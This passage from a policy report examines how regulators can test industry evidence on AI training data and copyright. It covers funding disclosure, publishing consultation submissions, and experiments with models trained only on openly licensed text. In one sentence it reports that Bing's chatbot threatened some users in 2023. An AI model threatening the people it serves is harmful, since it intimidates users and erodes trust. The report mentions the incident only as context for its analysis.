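The simplest procedure is to ask respondents who funded their evidence. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) recommends that Europe keep its opt-out and rejects an opt-in rule. Biga is an academic at Krakow University of Economics, and the Lisbon Council, a think tank, published the brief. A footnote on the first page discloses that Meta paid for the research. An official who saw only the conclusion might count it as independent academic support for the opt-out.

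Knowing about the money doesn't settle whether Biga is right. His recommendation is less favourable to Meta than Meta's request to the Commission, which was for no opt-out. The brief's framing may help Meta more than its recommendation does. Biga asks whether stronger protection for creators is worth the growth Europe would give up, which assumes that the lost growth would be large.

Academics do not always disclose their industry ties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 article by 17 researchers that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. Five of the 17, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and a co-founder of Databricks, had industry ties that the article didn't mention. The article was later updated to note that several authors had other affiliations, without specifying which.

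The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named the sponsors in its 2026 impact assessment, and two survey figures show why this is useful. In a Microsoft-commissioned survey, 39% of UK firms that already mine data cited legal risk as a barrier to using more AI. In an Office for National Statistics survey, about 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so both figures may be accurate. But the Microsoft figure alone would make copyright look like a much bigger obstacle than it is for most firms, and the department noted that it was unclear how much of that legal risk came from copyright.

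Disclosing who funded a study takes respondents a few minutes. The bigger risk is that readers will use the disclosure as an excuse to dismiss sound research. Officials would learn more if they also asked whether the sponsor could change or block the study, and whether it had paid for other studies that it did not publish.

### Publishing the submissions

Publishing submissions lets opponents and outsiders check firms' claims. The US Copyright Office put comments online and then allowed about five weeks for replies, which let publishers answer Meta and Microsoft point by point. Publication also made it possible to notice that a16z had quoted a reassuring figure from a paper whose overall findings on memorisation were less reassuring.

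Other governments publish less. Aaronson and Moreno report that Canada withholds comments for privacy reasons, and that Australia published 447 of the 510 submissions it received on responsible AI in 2023. Tran and colleagues had to use freedom of information law to get 146 comments that US agencies had not made public. The UK's copyright report quoted passages officials had chosen, so outsiders cannot see what most firms left out.

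If regulators publish submissions in full, some people will not describe how a chatbot affected their health or livelihood, because their employer could read it, and companies will leave out contract prices. Officials can remove names to protect individuals. For companies, they can do what competition authorities often do and ask for one complete version and one edited for the public. The public version would still show that the company had supplied a figure and what it said the figure proved.

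### Counting the answers

Headcounts mostly measure who chose to respond. Of the 326 comments that Aaronson and Moreno analysed from NTIA's consultation on open-weight models, 241 came from individuals and 30 from firms, so the overall percentages would mainly have reflected individuals' views. In Colombia's consultation on its AI roadmap, 57.5% of the 73 respondents came from academia, so the overall percentages would mainly have reflected academic opinion.

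Breaking the results down by sector is better, provided that officials collect the right information. Colombia's form asked about ethnicity, disability and sex, but it was so vague about organisations that researchers could not reliably tell who was speaking for a company. Broad sectors also put Getty Images and an AI lab in the same "technology" group if both sell image generators. It would help to ask respondents how they earn their income and who their largest shareholders and customers are. In its late-2025 submission to the White House, Scale AI would then have had to disclose Meta's stake in the company. These questions would add some paperwork, and a few firms will describe themselves too favourably.

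Template responses need different treatment. Officials in the UK copyright consultation counted each one separately, while Tran and colleagues deleted them, using software that flagged any two comments in a docket whose text was more than 90% the same. Two of the flagged comments complained about OpenAI and Google in identical words, but one writer was an animation artist and the other owned a small business serving entertainment companies. Deleting the second letter hides that the problem had reached suppliers as well as artists.

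It would be more accurate to treat the shared text as one argument, report how many people sent it, and keep whatever each sender added, though this takes longer than deletion. It will also get harder, because senders can now use chatbots to reword a campaign letter so that no two copies match. Officials would then have to compare arguments instead of wording, and two people can make the same argument independently.

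### Getting figures and documents

Regulators get vague answers when their questions aren't specific, as the ICO did when it asked about costs and benefits. To find out what licences cost, a regulator could ask each lab to list its contracts since 2023, with the price, the amount of text and the uses each one allows. It could also ask data vendors for the same details about the licences they sell.

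Figures can mislead regulators too. The UK's impact assessment puts the worldwide market for AI training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of all investment in AI in 2024. Data looks like a minor cost for developers partly because labs take so much of it without paying, so the figure doesn't show what a duty to pay would cost. Detailed questions also favour large companies, which have staff to answer them, so regulators could ask small firms for less.

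A regulator with legal powers can compel companies to disclose information instead of relying on goodwill. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their AI investments and partnerships, which it can do without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published a report a year later. A similar order might have revealed Anthropic's library of pirated books, which a voluntary consultation did not. These orders take time and involve legal fees, and the regulator must keep much of the material secret, so rivals can't correct it. Many bodies that consult on AI, including NTIA, have no such power and would need to work with one that does.

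Documents are of little use to officials who can't interpret them. Technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute worked on the studies of data filtering and data poisoning described earlier. They could check for themselves whether removing hazardous text from the training data made a model safer, instead of relying on a lab's claims. Such people are expensive to hire because labs pay far more than governments do. Some will have come from the companies they examine, as Michael Kratsios came to the White House from Scale AI, and others will later join them. Waiting periods between jobs reduce these conflicts of interest but make recruitment harder.

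Governments can also pay outsiders to gather evidence. The UK has commissioned research on how creative businesses license work to AI companies, and it is using a study of the AI sector to find out where copyright law holds British firms back. The government ordered this work because its consultation had left these questions open. Commissioned research is slow, and the researchers may still need data from the labs. The UK's research would have been more useful if the government had ordered it before the consultation and asked respondents to criticise the results.

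### Finding the people who did not write

None of these methods helps with people who never respond. Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia and found that none of the three governments had publicised theirs widely. They recommend broader advertising, regular online town halls, and efforts to reach groups that seldom take part. Australia came closest to this, with an online town hall for 345 people and several roundtables, though it did not publish who attended. Colombia's form had faults, but it let officials see which groups were missing.

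A general invitation to comment is probably not enough for consultations on training data. A mother who wrote about her son's epilepsy on a parenting forum doesn't know that a lab has copied her post. Officials could pay a random sample of people to attend a few sessions, show them what a typical training set contains, and ask what they think. This would cost far more per person than a web form. Participants also couldn't explain how a model works, but their answers would be evidence of what the public expects and finds acceptable, which the ICO needed for its balancing test.

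### Testing one claim

OpenAI told a House of Lords inquiry that nobody could train the best current models "without using copyrighted materials", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content*. The UK government quoted the statement in its impact assessment as part of its evidence that AI companies acknowledge using unlicensed material.

The claim is literally true but has no bearing on licensing. Copyright covers almost everything people have written recently, including Wikipedia articles and free software that anyone may reuse. A policymaker deciding whether to require licences needs to know whether a lab could train a competitive model using only works whose owners had agreed. Those works include openly licensed text, which is free to everyone, and text that a lab pays for. In its answer, OpenAI considered only a much poorer alternative,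 public domain books and drawings more than a century old.

OpenAI would have to pay for licences, and companies that sell licensed data have contradicted its claims without publishing tests. Neither side's statements should change an official's mind much. The best public evidence comes from researchers who trained models to test the question.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They left out text whose licensing was doubtful, including anything written by a language model and collections where they suspected that someone other than the owner had attached the licence. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which promote open datasets, and the funding came partly from the Mozilla Foundation and a venture capital firm. But they released the data and the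 models and reported the tests on which their models did badly, so their interest is a weaker reason for doubt than a lab's would be.

| Restricted model | What it trained on | Average score | Score of comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Openly licensed text | 40.8 | 43.7 for the same model trained on filtered web text |
| Comma, 7 billion parameters | Openly licensed text | 54.7 | 53.4 for Meta's first LLaMA, with the same amount of training; 71.3 for Alibaba's Qwen3, with 36 times as much |
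| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | Openly available text, without sites that had opted out | 47.3 | 51.5 for OLMo 3 (32 billion parameters); 67.7 for Qwen3.5 (27 billion) |

Each row uses a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a row. The first comparison is the fairest because Kandpal and colleagues changed nothing important except the text. The model scored about three points lower with openly licensed data, though that data gave better results than all the earlier datasets of openly licensed text.

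The second row shows that Comma, a model trained only on such text, can match LLaMA on average, though LLaMA came out about two years earlier, in early 2023. Comma was much better at writing code but scored 62.6 against LLaMA's 76.2 on a test of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues point out that performance on that test depends on subjects such as hobbies and sport, and on personal blogs and tutorials, which are scarce in their collection. This supports what developers told the ICO about needing varied data. Adding text from a parenting forum would probably improve performance on that test more than adding more research papers.

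The comparison with Qwen3 mixes two effects, since the models differed in both the source of the text and the amount of training. But the limited amount of open text is part of the problem. After filtering, the collection held roughly 460 billion tokens, so Kandpal and colleagues repeated many of the sources six times to reach a trillion. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion would take nearly 80 passes through the whole collection. A developer could add text in other languages or buy archives. The supply of open text is also growing, and about half of the collection dates from 2020 or later.

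Later work has narrowed the gap, though sometimes by loosening the definition of "licensed". In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters that matched models trained on one well-known set of filtered web text and came close to those trained on another. The best model in their comparison was still trained on web text. Their mixture includes government web pages with no explicit licence, which the researchers justify as fair use. It also includes a good deal of text written by language models. Those models had to have permissive licences, but the books and articles they were trained on may not have been licensed. If a data vendor cited this result as proof that licensed data is enough, an official would need to ask what the vendor meant by "licensed".

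*Anchored Decoding* (2026) is stricter. It includes a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on text from the Common Pile, and it reports that this model outperformed other open models of about that size. The model still performed worse than the 7-billion-parameter Comma and models trained on text with greater copyright risk.

Some research on opt-outs is easy to mistake for evidence on licensing. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured how much performance models lose when their training data leaves out websites that had told crawlers to stay away. Models with 1.5 billion parameters lost almost no general knowledge, but they did worse on specialised subjects such as biomedical research, where major publishers had opted out. This is good evidence that a small general model loses little when its developer respects opt-outs. It is weak evidence about the effects of an opt-in rule,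 under which the lab would lose every site that had not given permission.

The same caution applies to the last row of the table. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of models that Swiss public institutions trained on openly available text. They respected websites' opt-outs even for copies made before the sites had objected, but most owners of the text had never granted a licence. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the factual-knowledge scores in the table. The 70-billion-parameter model trailed a smaller Qwen model by 20 points. OLMo 3 and other models whose developers publish their training data also trailed the Qwen model by a wide margin, so the Swiss rules on opt-outs cannot be the whole explanation. Money, computing power and commercial labs' secret data may matter as much.

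The experiments show that a useful model can be built without unlicensed text. They also suggest that relying on openly licensed text alone leaves a real gap, especially in everyday knowledge. They don't show how a leading model would perform under the same limits, since nobody has published a test at that size, and none of these researchers tried adding large archives they had paid for.

A regulator could now ask labs for any internal test in which they removed unlicensed text from a large model's training data and kept everything else the same, and use legal powers if they refused. It could ask sellers what it would cost to fill the gaps in blogs, tutorials and conversation. If neither side had an answer, the regulator could pay for the experiment. The Swiss project shows that public institutions can train a model with 70 billion parameters on a public supercomputer, though not cheaply.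 Officials would also have to decide beforehand how far behind a model could fall and still count as competitive, because each side would otherwise choose the threshold that suits it.

### Does asking for more evidence delay needed rules?

Discounting self-interest takes time, and Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence can itself serve an industry. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s only had to keep saying that nobody had yet proved the harm, without having to prove that their products were safe. In 2024, members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047 used similar language about severe harms from AI.

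The evidence is also uneven before it reaches officials. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and harms that have never happened leave no data. Tran and colleagues add that companies often call for evidence-based policy while supplying less evidence than other commenters. They suggest that such calls may be a delaying tactic, though their data cannot show what the companies intended.

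The UK copyright debate shows how waiting can favour one side. The government has said it will not change the law until it is confident that the change will work. Meanwhile, labs can keep training abroad, and most British artists still cannot find out whether a lab has used their pictures. But the delay was a success for rights holders who feared a broad exception.

Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to register models and report incidents. They distinguish these process rules from rules that limit what a company may build. Process rules are most useful when little is known, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that the EU, the UK, the US and four other countries all have substantial room to do more. A government could therefore require labs to keep records of their training data now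 and decide later whether labs must pay for that data. However, record-keeping is mostly a fixed cost and would burden small developers most unless they were exempt or had lighter requirements.

The standard could also depend on how hard a mistake would be to reverse. A reporting duty that turns out to be pointless is easy to repeal. A duty to license everything might permanently drive out small developers, and a broad exception would let labs train models on works that nobody could later remove. The 17 researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise proposed something similar, reserving the high standard for "highly committal policy". Both groups want governments to gather more evidence, and they disagree mostly about how much officials should do in the meantime.

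A deadline would remove some of the benefit firms get from withholding information. A government could announce a fixed decision date and allow any firm to submit its licence prices in confidence until then. After that date, it would give no weight to a claim that licences are unaffordable from a firm that had not disclosed its prices. This works only for facts that the firm is known to have and is allowed to share, so the government would first have to ensure that confidentiality clauses in licensing contracts did not prevent disclosure to a regulator.
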